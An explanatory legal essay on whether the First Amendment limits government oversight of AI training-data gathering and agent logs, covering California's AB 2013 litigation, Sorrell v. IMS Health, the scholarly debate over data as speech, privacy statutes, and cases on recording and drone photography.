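# Data Gathering as Protected Speech and the Oversight of AI Training and Monitoring

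## The constitutional question and the oversight measures it touches

The US First Amendment forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". Courts have extended this protection, though not consistently, to activity that precedes speech, such as filming police officers in public, and to activity that resembles trade, such as the sale of doctors' prescribing records in the Supreme Court's 2011 decision *Sorrell v. IMS Health*.

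Companies that build artificial intelligence gather information on a very large scale. They train their models on huge collections of text, images and code, and they obtain much of it by scraping, which means copying content from websites automatically and in bulk. Many also sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as booking a trip or rewriting a company's software. Lawmakers want to see into both. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the American West, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

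The constitutional question is whether the First Amendment limits how far government may oversee the collection of AI training data and the conduct of AI agents. Such a limit could rest on a right to gather data or on the separate rule against compelled speech, which is speech the government requires a person or company to make.

In this debate, data gathering means collecting information by any method, including scraping, recording and sensing. Sensing means capturing information about the physical world with devices such as cameras, microphones and drones.

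### Three ways to oversee an AI company

A provenance requirement obliges a developer to document or disclose where its training data came from and how it obtained them. In a July brief to the Ninth Circuit, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), two policy organisations and a group of AI researchers explained the purpose of such a requirement. They argued that undisclosed data can hide personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, and benchmark contamination, which happens when a model has trained on questions from a test later used to measure it. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, of its own brief in the same appeal, stresses the needs of users, who make decisions about these systems as consumers and as citizens. Users may learn little from the disclosures, however.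 Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on a particular drawing. A summary under California's AB 2013 may reveal a dataset and the period of collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

Readers of a published summary also have to trust the developer's account. In a training-data audit, a regulator, an appointed auditor or an outside researcher examines the datasets or the developer's records about them, and can check the summary against them. An audit can also cover material too sensitive to publish, such as medical records.

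An agent log is a stored record of an AI agent's actions, inputs and outputs. Its main use is investigating what went wrong. If an agent deletes a customer database or pays the wrong supplier, an investigator can use the log to trace which instruction the agent received and what it did next.

These labels can hide large differences. A state could require a developer to keep a provenance file in its own archive, show it to an official, or post it online. Sorting rules by what they make a company do and who ends up with the information helps show these differences. A rule may restrict collection, or it may require a company to publish information, give an official access to it, or keep records.

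Suppose a state passes a law, the Sample Act, that does all four. It binds companies that develop AI systems for the public.

| Duty under the Sample Act | What it does | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Publish a summary of training-data sources. | Requires publication | Everyone, including competitors and people considering a lawsuit |
| (b) Let a state auditor examine samples of the data in confidence. | Requires access for an official | One auditor, who must keep it secret |
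| (c) Keep agent logs for six months. | Requires record-keeping | Nobody at first; a regulator or litigant needs some other legal power to see the logs |
| (d) Do not collect data from websites that have opted out. | Restricts collection | Nobody; the company itself receives less |

Duty (a) is modelled on AB 2013. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes that law as requiring a developer to post the general sources and characteristics of its data, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Duty (d) depends on site owners having some recognised way to refuse, such as a machine-readable notice.

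None of the four duties dictates what a model may say. A company objecting to duty (d) would probably invoke a right to gather data, and one objecting to duty (a) would invoke the rule against compelled speech. Duties (b) and (c) fit those complaints less neatly, because the auditor looks at existing files and six months of logs may go unread. Courts can also block some duties in a package and leave others in place. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

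### Whom the First Amendment binds, and what it covers

Only government can violate the First Amendment. Its text restricts Congress, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the restriction to the states. Lawyers call this limit the state-action doctrine. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), two producers sued a private nonprofit that ran public access cable channels in Manhattan and had suspended them from its services after they made a film criticising it. New York City had chosen the nonprofit to run the channels and the state regulated it heavily, but the Supreme Court held that neither fact made it a state actor.

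A website that blocks a scraper therefore does not infringe the scraper's First Amendment rights. The Sample Act can be challenged under the First Amendment because a legislature wrote it, and companies as well as people can hold speech rights against the state. Government can also infringe those rights without passing a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, notes that an official may not coerce one private party into suppressing another's speech.

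A company's objection can succeed only if the First Amendment covers the regulated activity. Tushnet (2017), in *The Coverage/Protection Distinction in the Law of Freedom of Speech*, defines coverage as the activities whose regulation courts evaluate by invoking the First Amendment, and protection as the conditions under which a regulation violates it. A court can therefore find that the Amendment covers an activity and still uphold a law that restricts it.

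Much speech falls outside the First Amendment's coverage. Schauer's *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* points out that antitrust law, securities regulation and most of the law of evidence control what people say, yet lawyers understand them to lie beyond the Amendment's reach. Prosecutors can charge two executives who fix prices in conversation without any First Amendment inquiry. Laws aimed at conduct may also escape review when they happen to affect a speaker. The Congressional Research Service cites a decision that let officials enforce a public health regulation against premises that sold books. The regulation was generally applicable, meaning that it bound everyone alike and did not single out speech or speakers.

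Judges disagree about where First Amendment coverage ends. A 2021 Texas law restricted how large social media platforms remove and rank their users' posts. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, thought this moderation was "not speech." In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that view for feeds like Facebook's, reasoning that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression, much as an editor's choices are. Data gathering raises the coverage question at an earlier stage. The Congressional Research Service counts both creating and disseminating speech as speech, but a company that copies a million web pages into storage has not yet communicated anything to anyone.

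### Levels of scrutiny

Once a court finds that the First Amendment covers what a law regulates, it usually picks a level of scrutiny, a test of how strong the government's reason must be and how closely the law must fit that reason. Rational-basis review is less demanding than these tests and is the minimum that every American law must meet. Under it, a judge upholds a law if any reasonably conceivable facts would justify it. Courts use rational-basis review for speech that the Amendment leaves unprotected, such as fraud and obscenity, and sometimes for ordinary conduct. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court gave the example of New York's old ban on selling sexual material to minors, which it had upheld in 1968.

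Courts apply Zauderer review, named for a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, to laws that require businesses to disclose facts. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* places it between rational-basis review and intermediate scrutiny. The information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the disclosure requirement must reasonably relate to a sufficient government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts have used the test to judge country-of-origin labels on meat, but judges still disagree about how far it extends beyond misleading advertisements.

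Intermediate scrutiny is harder to pass. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive option. This test usually applies to content-neutral laws, which regulate speech without regard to its subject or message, such as a city's controls on the volume of music at a park bandshell. Restrictions on commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes or closely concerns a commercial transaction (its outer limits are disputed), face a version called the Central Hudson test, after a 1980 case. The government's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it and be no more extensive than necessary.

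Strict scrutiny applies to most content-based laws, which target speech because of its subject or message. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws survive this test. In 2004 the Supreme Court left in place an order blocking a federal law that made it a crime to post material harmful to minors for commercial purposes. The Court reasoned that the government had not ruled out that filtering software on home computers would protect children just as well.

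A law that requires a company to publish particular information is content-based in this sense because the state chooses the subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore treat strict scrutiny as the default for compelled speech, with the Central Hudson and Zauderer tests available if the speech is commercial. A dispute over duty (a) of the Sample Act would largely be about which test to use.

*Paxton* shows how much that choice can affect the outcome, because three courts applied three different standards to the same Texas law. If more than a third of a website's content was sexual material harmful to minors, the law required the site to check that visitors were adults. A federal trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, again because filtering software seemed a less restrictive option. The Fifth Circuit applied rational-basis review and threw out the judge's order. The Supreme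 Court then applied intermediate scrutiny, because it found that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, and upheld the law six to three.

### What a court decides, and when

A company can challenge a statute in court without first breaking it and being fined. It will often ask the judge for a preliminary injunction, which stops the state from enforcing the law while the case goes on. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and whether fairness to both sides and the public interest favor one. Evidence and argument are usually incomplete at this stage. The parties contest the facts fully later, before the final judgment, but either side may appeal the injunction ruling immediately.

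An early ruling is therefore a prediction of the final outcome. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended their licences over unpaid court fines, and the state repealed the law before trial. The Supreme Court held that the drivers could not collect legal fees as the prevailing party, because a preliminary injunction does not conclusively settle anyone's rights. The Court pointed to an earlier case in which the plaintiff had won a preliminary injunction but lost the final judgment. Denying an injunction is just as provisional. In March 2026, a federal judge denied xAI a preliminary injunction against AB 2013, which left the law in force without finally deciding whether it is constitutional.

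Such an order is also limited in reach. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* that federal courts likely lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which bar the government from enforcing a measure against anyone. A developer that wins early relief can expect the order to protect only itself while the state continues to enforce the law against its competitors.

The form of the challenge also matters. An as-applied challenge argues that a law is unconstitutional on the facts of the challenger's own case, while a facial challenge attacks the law as a whole. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's description of as-applied challenges as "the basic building blocks of constitutional adjudication", and the Court has deliberately made facial challenges hard to win. Outside free-speech cases, the challenger generally has to show that the law has no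 valid application, or at least no plainly legitimate sweep. The First Amendment standard is somewhat easier to meet, requiring the challenger to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

The Supreme Court decided *Moody* on this point. Trade groups had brought facial challenges to the Texas law and a similar one in Florida, and both appeals courts had focused on feeds such as Facebook's. The Supreme Court sent the cases back. It held that a judge must first determine everything a law covers, which for these two statutes might also include Gmail's filters or payments on Venmo. The judge must then decide which of those applications are unconstitutional and weigh them against the rest.

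Duty (c) of the Sample Act would call for the same analysis. A newsroom whose agent sifts leaked documents could bring an as-applied challenge and argue only about that use. A trade association that challenged the logging duty on its face would also have to address its application to an agent that reorders printer paper.

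## When information itself counts as speech

The Supreme Court came closest to deciding whether data is speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a dispute over how drug companies sell to doctors. Companies fighting privacy laws have cited the case since, and xAI now cites it against AB 2013. Much of the argument is about how much of the opinion binds other courts.

### Vermont and the prescription records

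Patients in the United States need a licensed prescriber's approval to get a prescription drug, so manufacturers aim much of their marketing at doctors. Sales representatives called detailers visit doctors' offices to promote branded drugs, which earn far more than generics. A detailer who knows what a doctor already prescribes can prepare a better pitch.

Pharmacies have that information because they record who wrote each prescription they fill. Many sold these records to data miners such as IMS Health, which analysed them and sold the results to manufacturers.

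In 2007 Vermont restricted this trade. The law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat's article *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2012) divides the statute into three bans. Pharmacies could not sell records that identified the prescriber or disclose them for marketing, and manufacturers could not use them for marketing. A doctor could lift the bans by consenting. The law still allowed many other uses, including health-care research. Vermont could have given the records to academic organisations that wanted to persuade doctors not to prescribe brand-name drugs.

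New Hampshire and Maine had similar laws, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Boston, upheld both. In the New Hampshire case, it compared prescribing data to beef jerky, a product that a state may regulate without a free-speech inquiry. But the Second Circuit, which covers Vermont, struck down Vermont's law, reasoning that the First Amendment protects even dry facts that advocate nothing. The Supreme Court took the case to settle the conflict and ruled against Vermont by six votes to three.

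### What the Court held and what it only suggested

The law let pharmacies share prescribers' records with almost anyone for almost any purpose except marketing. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, called this restriction content-based, because it depended on what the user of the records wanted to say, and speaker-based, because it singled out manufacturers. In its written findings, the legislature had complained that drug marketing often conflicted with the state's goals and gave doctors a one-sided picture. To Kennedy, this showed that Vermont was targeting a viewpoint.

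Vermont replied that it had only regulated a commercial practice and that any effect on speech was incidental. Kennedy thought the law's purpose was to burden detailers. He compared it to a statute forbidding trade magazines to buy ink, which would interfere with publishing even though ink is not speech.

Kennedy therefore applied heightened scrutiny, without deciding how strict it should be. He went through the Central Hudson test for commercial speech and said Vermont would lose under that test or a stricter one. Vermont's main justifications were doctors' privacy and lower medical costs. Kennedy answered that a law allowing pharmacies to share the records so widely did little for privacy. The state hoped to lower costs by making truthful marketing less persuasive, which he considered an illegitimate way to win an argument with the drug companies.

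The Court held only that heightened scrutiny applies when a state denies information to particular speakers because of the marketing they want to do with it, while leaving it available to others, and that Vermont's law failed that scrutiny.

Vermont also argued that selling the records was conduct, like selling any other product, and not speech. Kennedy wrote that the Court had already treated creating and disseminating information as speech, and that there was "a strong argument" for treating prescribers' records the same way. He referred to "the rule that information is speech" but didn't decide whether it covered the records because, he said, the case would come out the same way even if they were a "mere commodity".

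Such remarks are dicta, meaning statements that the result of the case does not depend on. Lower courts are free to depart from them, although they take the Supreme Court's dicta seriously. Bhagwat reads these remarks as a strong hint, and he sees in them no doubt and no suggestion that factual information is a lesser form of speech. But Kennedy also hinted in the other direction. He wrote that Vermont might have had a stronger position if it had banned the sale or disclosure of the records except in narrow circumstances, and he pointed to the federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, as a more coherent policy. A state could conclude from the opinion that a broad privacy law is the safest kind.

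No party in *Sorrell* challenged the duty to keep prescription records. Kennedy noted that pharmacies receive prescribers' names as a matter of business routine and federal law, and Vermont's rules required pharmacies to keep records of them. IMS Health and the manufacturers wanted more freedom to use those records, so they had no reason to attack the requirement. The Court therefore did not rule on whether government may require a company to keep records. A developer who cited *Sorrell* against duty (c) of the Sample Act, which requires six months of agent logs, would have to rely on dicta from the case. A state could not cite the case as approval of logging either.

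Justice Stephen Breyer, whose dissent Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan joined, did think it mattered that the information "exists only by virtue of government regulation." He wrote that the Court had never found that the First Amendment stops government from restricting the use of information gathered under a regulatory mandate, whether officials or private firms hold it. His larger objection was that Vermont had regulated the commerce of an already heavily regulated industry, and that judges should ask only whether it had done so reasonably. He would also have upheld the law under the Central Hudson test. He warned that the majority had opened "a Pandora's Box" of challenges to ordinary regulation.

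Bhagwat has his own fears about *Sorrell*, but he finds Breyer's record-keeping argument weak. Breyer never explained why a fact stops being speech because a regulation made someone write it down. The one precedent he cited concerned information that the Los Angeles police held about arrested people, and a government's power over its own files is little evidence of its power over a pharmacy's. The argument also doesn't cover data that companies collect without a mandate, which is most of what data brokers sell.

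### The argument that data is speech

In *Is Data Speech?*, the law professor Jane Bambauer (2014) argued that data is speech, a conclusion Kennedy had stopped short of in *Sorrell* three years earlier. She defines data as a fixed record of a fact, a definition that covers cash-register tapes, portrait photographs, and web server logs.

Bambauer does not claim that information is always speech. A car that hits a barrier may leave a streak of paint, and an investigator could work out from it when the crash happened and how fast the car was going. A city that repaints the barrier is still not censoring anyone. Her argument is about why governments regulate data, and it goes roughly like this:

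1. Passing on facts that you already have is speech.
2. If sharing a record is speech, making the record must have some protection too. Otherwise a state could allow people to sell books and forbid them to print any.
3. The First Amendment protects learning and thinking as well as talking. People therefore have a right to create knowledge, in the sense that government may not deliberately stop them from finding things out without good reason.
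4. When it is unclear whether an activity counts as speech, judges should look at the government's motive for regulating it.
5. The motive of a data-privacy law is to keep somebody from learning something.

It follows that data-privacy laws must undergo First Amendment scrutiny.

Plenty of case law supports Bambauer's claim about passing on facts. The Supreme Court has protected pharmacies' right to advertise drug prices and a brewer's right to print alcohol content on its labels. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated computer code that unlocked encrypted DVDs as speech, but it still upheld the order against posting the code because the code also performed a function when a person ran it.

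The claim about making records is more contested. Courts have often treated mechanical recording as conduct, so a reporter's handwritten notes have had more protection than video on the reporter's phone. Bambauer thinks this distinction merely favours old technology. She asks what a court would do if Congress ordered scientists to destroy mechanically captured climate data and stop drilling core samples. It is hard to believe that judges would see no First Amendment problem just because machines took the readings.

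The right to create knowledge is the most inventive part of Bambauer's argument. She relies on several lines of cases, including those on a right to receive information. She also uses *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Court refused to let a state punish a man for having obscene films in his own home, reasoning that government may not control private thoughts. None of these decisions announced a general right to learn, and Bambauer admits that courts have been slow to develop one.

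The motive test matters most, because it lets Bambauer avoid defining speech. A ban on theft stops a thief from reading the book he meant to steal, but it raises no free-speech question because legislators passed it to protect property. A ban on storing customers' locations is different, because its purpose is to prevent a company from knowing where they have been. Bambauer applies the test consistently, accepting that it also reaches HIPAA, trade-secret law and statutes against hacking, which most lawyers do not regard as speech regulation.

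She also argues that knowledge lost in this way can matter a great deal. Merck sold the arthritis drug Vioxx for more than five years before withdrawing it in 2004, and the drug caused at least 88,000 heart attacks in that time. The Food and Drug Administration became convinced of the danger only after analysing data on 1.4 million patients. One researcher later estimated that access to 100 million patient records would have revealed the link in three months. HIPAA permits research on medical records without patients' consent under strict conditions, so the example shows the harm of making records harder to use more than the effect of a ban.

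Bambauer's conclusion concerns only what the previous section called coverage. She wants courts to ask whether a privacy law is justified, and she expects some laws, perhaps many, to be justified. In her view, a man whose visitors secretly filmed him in his own home might still win his case because the interest in being left alone there is so strong.

### Commodities, confidences and private speech

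Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, rejects the argument at its first step. His earlier article, *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment*, uses Schauer's point about the limits of First Amendment coverage to defend consumer-privacy rules. Richards considers personal data that moves between companies closer to a commodity than to expression, and he thinks rules about it belong with other commercial regulation.

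In *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional*, Richards reads *Sorrell* as a case about a badly written law. He argues that Vermont's statute discriminated by viewpoint and would have been unconstitutional even if it had regulated unprotected speech, and that its real defect was that it regulated too little. Almost every economic rule affects the flow of some data, and he worries that if each one needed a First Amendment defence, unelected judges would set information policy in place of legislatures.

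Bambauer's answer uses Schauer's example of price-fixing. Antitrust law punishes the agreement to fix prices, she says, and the executives' words are only evidence of it. A privacy law has no target beyond the disclosure itself.

This works for price-fixing but less well for the duties of doctors and lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets because of what disclosure would reveal. Few people think that a state violates the First Amendment when it disciplines a psychiatrist for gossiping about patients. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School builds a defence of privacy law on that example. He argues that companies which collect their users' data while inviting their trust can owe them duties of loyalty and confidentiality, much as professionals do, and that the First Amendment leaves room for the state to enforce those duties. The idea fits a search engine or an email provider fairly well, but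 it is less useful when a data broker or a company that scrapes websites has never had any relationship with the person concerned.

Bhagwat agrees with Bambauer about the law but calls its consequences for privacy dramatic and extremely troubling. He concludes that the weight of precedent "vastly supports" the view that disclosing information is speech, and he finds almost no authority for the opposite view. In a later article, *When Speech Is Not “Speech”*, he describes how the Supreme Court created the problem. The Court defined speech to include all sharing of information, shrank the categories of speech that receive less protection, and applied strict scrutiny to laws that regulate protected speech by content. Together these moves put nearly every privacy law at risk, because a privacy law has to say which information it protects and so nearly always regulates by content.

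According to Bambauer, Bhagwat's solution is to classify personal data as speech of purely private concern, which the state may regulate more freely. The idea has a basis in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the Supreme Court gave a false credit report less protection than speech on public issues. Bambauer replies that matters of private concern can become matters of public concern. Credit reports became a subject of national argument after the mortgage crisis, and old temperature readings that once interested nobody are now central to the debate about climate change.

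The two camps differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. Richards accepts that a data law that disfavors one side of a debate is unconstitutional, and Bambauer accepts that many privacy rules serve strong interests. They disagree about who must justify their position in court. Bambauer would require the state to produce evidence of harm each time a company challenges a limit on data. Richards would let a privacy law stand unless it does something unusual, as Vermont's did.

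### Privacy laws in court since *Sorrell*

In litigation, the dispute is now between a broad and a narrow reading of *Sorrell*. Data brokers in a New Jersey case have relied on the broad reading to argue that creating and disseminating information is always protected speech, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. In its brief in the same case, *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), EPIC contends that *Sorrell* requires scrutiny only of restrictions that discriminate by viewpoint, and that courts should judge data-protection laws one by one.

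Courts have more often reached the results that the narrow reading supports, though rarely through EPIC's reasoning. Judges usually accept or assume that disclosing personal data is speech, which is the broad reading's main claim about coverage. They then decline to apply strict scrutiny and uphold the law, so the data companies lose on protection.

The pattern is older than *Sorrell*. In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), a credit bureau challenged federal limits on selling information from consumers' credit files. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, treated the reports as speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the limits. Two years earlier, in *U.S. West v. FCC*, another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, had struck down rules that required phone companies to get customers' consent before using their calling records for marketing. That court treated the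 advertisements the company wanted to send as the speech, as Kennedy later would in *Sorrell*, and never held that the calling records were speech.

Michigan's law on reading and viewing records has survived a challenge that relied on *Sorrell*. The law bars businesses that sell books, recordings or videos from disclosing what a customer bought. In *Boelter v. Hearst* (2016), a *Country Living* subscriber sued the magazine's publisher for passing her details to data miners. Hearst argued that the First Amendment protected the disclosure. A federal judge in New York treated it as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and let the lawsuit go ahead. Michigan had protected a recognisable kind of privacy, since a list of someone's reading can reveal a great deal about their beliefs, whereas Vermont had set out to hamper one side of an argument.

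The same question arose in Maine, where a 2019 law required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or selling browsing histories and other personal information. In *ACA Connects v. Frey*, industry groups objected that the law restricted internet providers but not Google or Facebook, which sounds much like the speaker-based discrimination in *Sorrell*. In 2020 a federal judge nonetheless applied the intermediate test for commercial speech and refused to strike the law down on the written pleadings. The groups dropped their suit in 2022, so the court never ruled on a full record.

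Companies have done better in the Ninth Circuit, where xAI's appeal is pending. In *IMDb.com v. Becerra* (2020), that court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California law that required certain entertainment websites to remove an actor's age on request. The law was meant to reduce age discrimination in Hollywood. In 2023 a federal judge in California went further and relied on *Sorrell* to hold that the state's limits on collecting and selling children's data regulated speech. The Ninth Circuit threw out that part of the order the next year because the judge had not worked through everything the provisions cover, as *Moody* requires in a facial challenge. It did not reject the judge's reading of *Sorrell*.

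IMDb published its facts to the public, while Hearst passed a list of subscribers to other businesses, and that difference explains much of the pattern. Courts protect facts most strongly when a speaker offers them to the public, and more readily see ordinary commerce when one company sells another a file about its customers. A scraped training dataset resembles the customer file in that the public never sees it, but much of its content was already public.

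The theory can also protect privacy. Vermont's law had restricted the disclosure of data, but New York City required delivery services such as DoorDash to give restaurants the contact details of customers who ordered from them, including email and home addresses. The companies objected under the First Amendment and won in the trial court. The Second Circuit held the law unconstitutional on 5 August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the city (WLF 2026).

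The main test under way is the New Jersey case. In 2020, a lawyer with a grudge found a federal judge's home address, went there, killed the judge's son Daniel and shot the judge's husband. New Jersey responded with Daniel's Law, which lets judges and certain other officials demand that websites and data brokers remove their home addresses and unpublished phone numbers (EPIC, 2025). Atlas Data Privacy, a company, sends these demands on behalf of subscribers and sues companies that ignore them. About 19,000 people had signed up, according to the Third Circuit opinion that New Jersey Courts published, and Atlas shares any damages with them.

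The brokers asked a federal trial court to dismiss the suits, arguing that Daniel's Law regulates speech by its content and must face strict scrutiny. The court agreed that the law is content-based but refused to dismiss the suits. FIRE's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, a case page by a free-speech group that sides with the brokers, reports that the court treated the statute as a privacy law, subject to a less demanding test. One of the court's reasons, according to Mondaq's *Daniel's Law Is Constitutional, Judge Rules*, was that the officials' home addresses and unlisted phone numbers are not a matter of public significance. This resembles the distinction between public and private concern that Bhagwat wants to use and Bambauer distrusts.

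The trial court has since applied the law to political speech, which normally receives the strongest First Amendment protection. Sterling Data, which serves Democratic campaigns and fundraisers, argued that its use of the addresses was different. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026) reported on 23 April that the court accepted that Daniel's Law regulated political speech in this case but upheld it anyway. If higher courts agree, a state will be able to defend a well-targeted takedown rule even when it applies to a campaign's address list.

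Meanwhile the brokers had appealed the earlier ruling to the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. That court first asked the New Jersey Supreme Court what state of mind a company must have to be liable. On 12 August 2026 the state court answered that the law contains no such requirement, as the law firm Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026) explains. A broker that overlooks a request by mistake can therefore owe damages. This may hurt New Jersey's case, because in other areas, such as libel, the U.S. Supreme Court has required some degree of fault before a speaker has to pay.

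The constitutional question then went back to the Third Circuit, according to another law firm, Klein Moynihan, in *Managing Partner David Klein Weighs In*. Based on earlier cases, its judges can treat a home address on a people-search website either like an actor's age on IMDb, which the state could not order a publisher to remove, or like a name on Hearst's subscriber list.

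## Recording and sensing as steps toward speech

IMS Health, Hearst and the New Jersey data brokers already held the facts they wanted to pass on. Someone who wants a photograph, a sound recording or an aerial map has to make it first, and many laws limit where people may point a camera, fly a drone or run a microphone. People who challenge such laws usually argue that speech depends on gathering the material for it, so the First Amendment must protect the gathering too.

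### The right to record

In 2007 Simon Glik used his phone to film police officers arresting a young man on Boston Common because he thought they were using too much force. The officers arrested him on charges that included violating the Massachusetts wiretap law, which bans secret recording. He was not convicted, and he sued. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), the First Circuit held that the First Amendment protects filming government officials in public spaces, because citizens need information about officials to hold them to account. The court denied the officers immunity from the suit because it considered this right already well settled.

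A year later, in *ACLU v. Alvarez*, the Seventh Circuit gave a more general reason to protect recording. At the time, Illinois made it a crime to record almost any conversation without everyone's consent, even a loud one in the street. The Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted to openly record police officers working in public but feared prosecution. The court reasoned that a right to publish a recording would be worth little if the state could forbid people to make one. Bambauer relies on the same reasoning when she argues that data is speech.

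The court found that the Illinois law probably failed even intermediate scrutiny, because the state's interest in private conversation had little to do with officers speaking loudly enough for bystanders to hear. It ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the ACLU's project. Judge Richard Posner dissented. He saw no basis for the new right in the text or original understanding of the First Amendment, and he worried about the privacy of the people on the recordings.

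The Tenth Circuit applied similar reasoning to data about the natural world in 2017. Wyoming had penalised people who crossed private land to collect "resource data", which included photographs and samples. The court held that collecting such data creates speech, and that without protection for this step, a government could suppress speech by preventing its creation.

The Ninth Circuit used the broadest language in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018). After an undercover video showed workers abusing animals at an Idaho dairy farm, the state banned recording a farm's operations without the owner's consent. The court called recording "inherently expressive", since the person with the camera chooses the angle, the lighting and what to include. Because the ban singled out one subject, the court applied strict scrutiny and struck it down.

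Judge Morgan Christen (2025) writes in *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* that every federal appeals court to address the question has protected at least some recordings, and she cites nine besides her own, the Ninth Circuit. Few of them have gone as far as *Wasden*. In 2023, the Fourth Circuit sided with undercover animal-rights activists but refused to say that all recording is speech, asking whether a hidden camera in a chief executive's home would count.

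### No unrestrained right to gather information

An older line of Supreme Court cases supports the opposite view. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the State Department refused to validate the passport of an American who wanted to visit Cuba to learn about conditions there. The Court agreed that the travel ban reduced the flow of information, but treated it as a limit on action. It reasoned that almost any restriction could be described as a loss of data. For example, keeping strangers out of the White House makes it harder to find out how the country is run, but nobody has a First Amendment right to enter. The Court said the right to speak does not include "the unrestrained right to gather information".

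*Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) concerned reporters who refused to tell grand juries what confidential sources had shown and told them, including one who had watched two people make hashish. The Court accepted that newsgathering deserves some protection and that forcing reporters to testify might hamper it, but held that reporters had to testify like anyone else. It added that a reporter who steals documents or taps a telephone commits a crime even if the result is newsworthy.

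In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a broadcaster asked to film inside a California county jail where a prisoner had killed himself, and the sheriff refused. The Supreme Court ruled for the sheriff. According to the lead opinion, the press has no greater right of access than the public, and the case now stands for the principle that a right to gather news does not require others to supply it.

Lower courts reconcile the two lines of cases mainly by asking what the law regulates and what the person could already do lawfully. The traveller in *Zemel* and the broadcaster in *Houchins* wanted access that the government had refused, and the *Branzburg* reporters wanted an exemption from a duty that bound everyone. Glik was standing in a public park, looking at something anyone could see, and the police used a recording law against him. Courts therefore usually apply First Amendment scrutiny to laws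 aimed at the act of recording, but may apply little or none to laws on trespass, theft or travel, even when those laws make information much harder to get.

Christen draws a similar line between direct and remote burdens. A government that banned celluloid film would suppress cinema as surely as if it banned movies. But she doubts that the First Amendment would always apply to a logging law that happens to raise the price of paper.

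This leaves automatic recording unsettled. Christen contrasts Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, plainly an expressive recording, with footage from a shop's security camera that the owner regularly deletes. She finds it "far from obvious" that the footage counts as expression, and she leaves the question open. Bhagwat argues that speech requires an audience, while Seth Kreimer, whom Christen also cites, thinks the First Amendment can protect a recording that nobody else will ever see.

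### Drones over Texas

Texas has two sets of drone rules, which the Fifth Circuit treated differently. The no-fly rules make it a crime to fly a drone less than 400 feet above a prison, a large sports venue or critical infrastructure such as a refinery. The surveillance rules make it a crime to photograph a person or private property from a drone with intent to conduct surveillance. The surveillance rules have at least 21 exceptions, including for professors and the military, but none for the press. People may also photograph public property and anyone who consents.

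Joseph Pappalardo, a freelance journalist, stopped using his drone in Texas after a boss warned him the company would not pay for his legal defence, and he missed chances to photograph the damage from Hurricane Harvey. At an apartment fire in 2018, a police officer told another photographer that he had broken the law by taking pictures and would break it again by publishing them. Pappalardo and two press associations sued, and in 2022 a federal judge held that both sets of rules violated the First Amendment on their face.

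The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in January 2024. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, Judge Don Willett (2024) relied on *Zemel* for the no-fly rules. He wrote that flying a drone over a stadium expresses nothing and that the rules were "flight restrictions, not speech restrictions". He held that the First Amendment did not cover them at all, although they stopped photographers from taking pictures from directly overhead.

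The surveillance rules did raise a First Amendment question, because the Fifth Circuit had recognised a right to film the police. Willett held that restrictions on filming in general are subject to some scrutiny, and applied intermediate scrutiny "in an abundance of caution". The photographers wanted strict scrutiny, arguing that an official would have to look at a picture to decide whether it was illegal. Willett answered that legality depended on how the picture was taken. The same picture of a back garden would be lawful if taken from a helicopter, a tall ladder or "even a really big trampoline".

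The court upheld the Texas rules because the state had a substantial interest in privacy, and because drones are small, quiet and able to capture images that an ordinary photographer cannot. It left room for a journalist to challenge a particular prosecution later.

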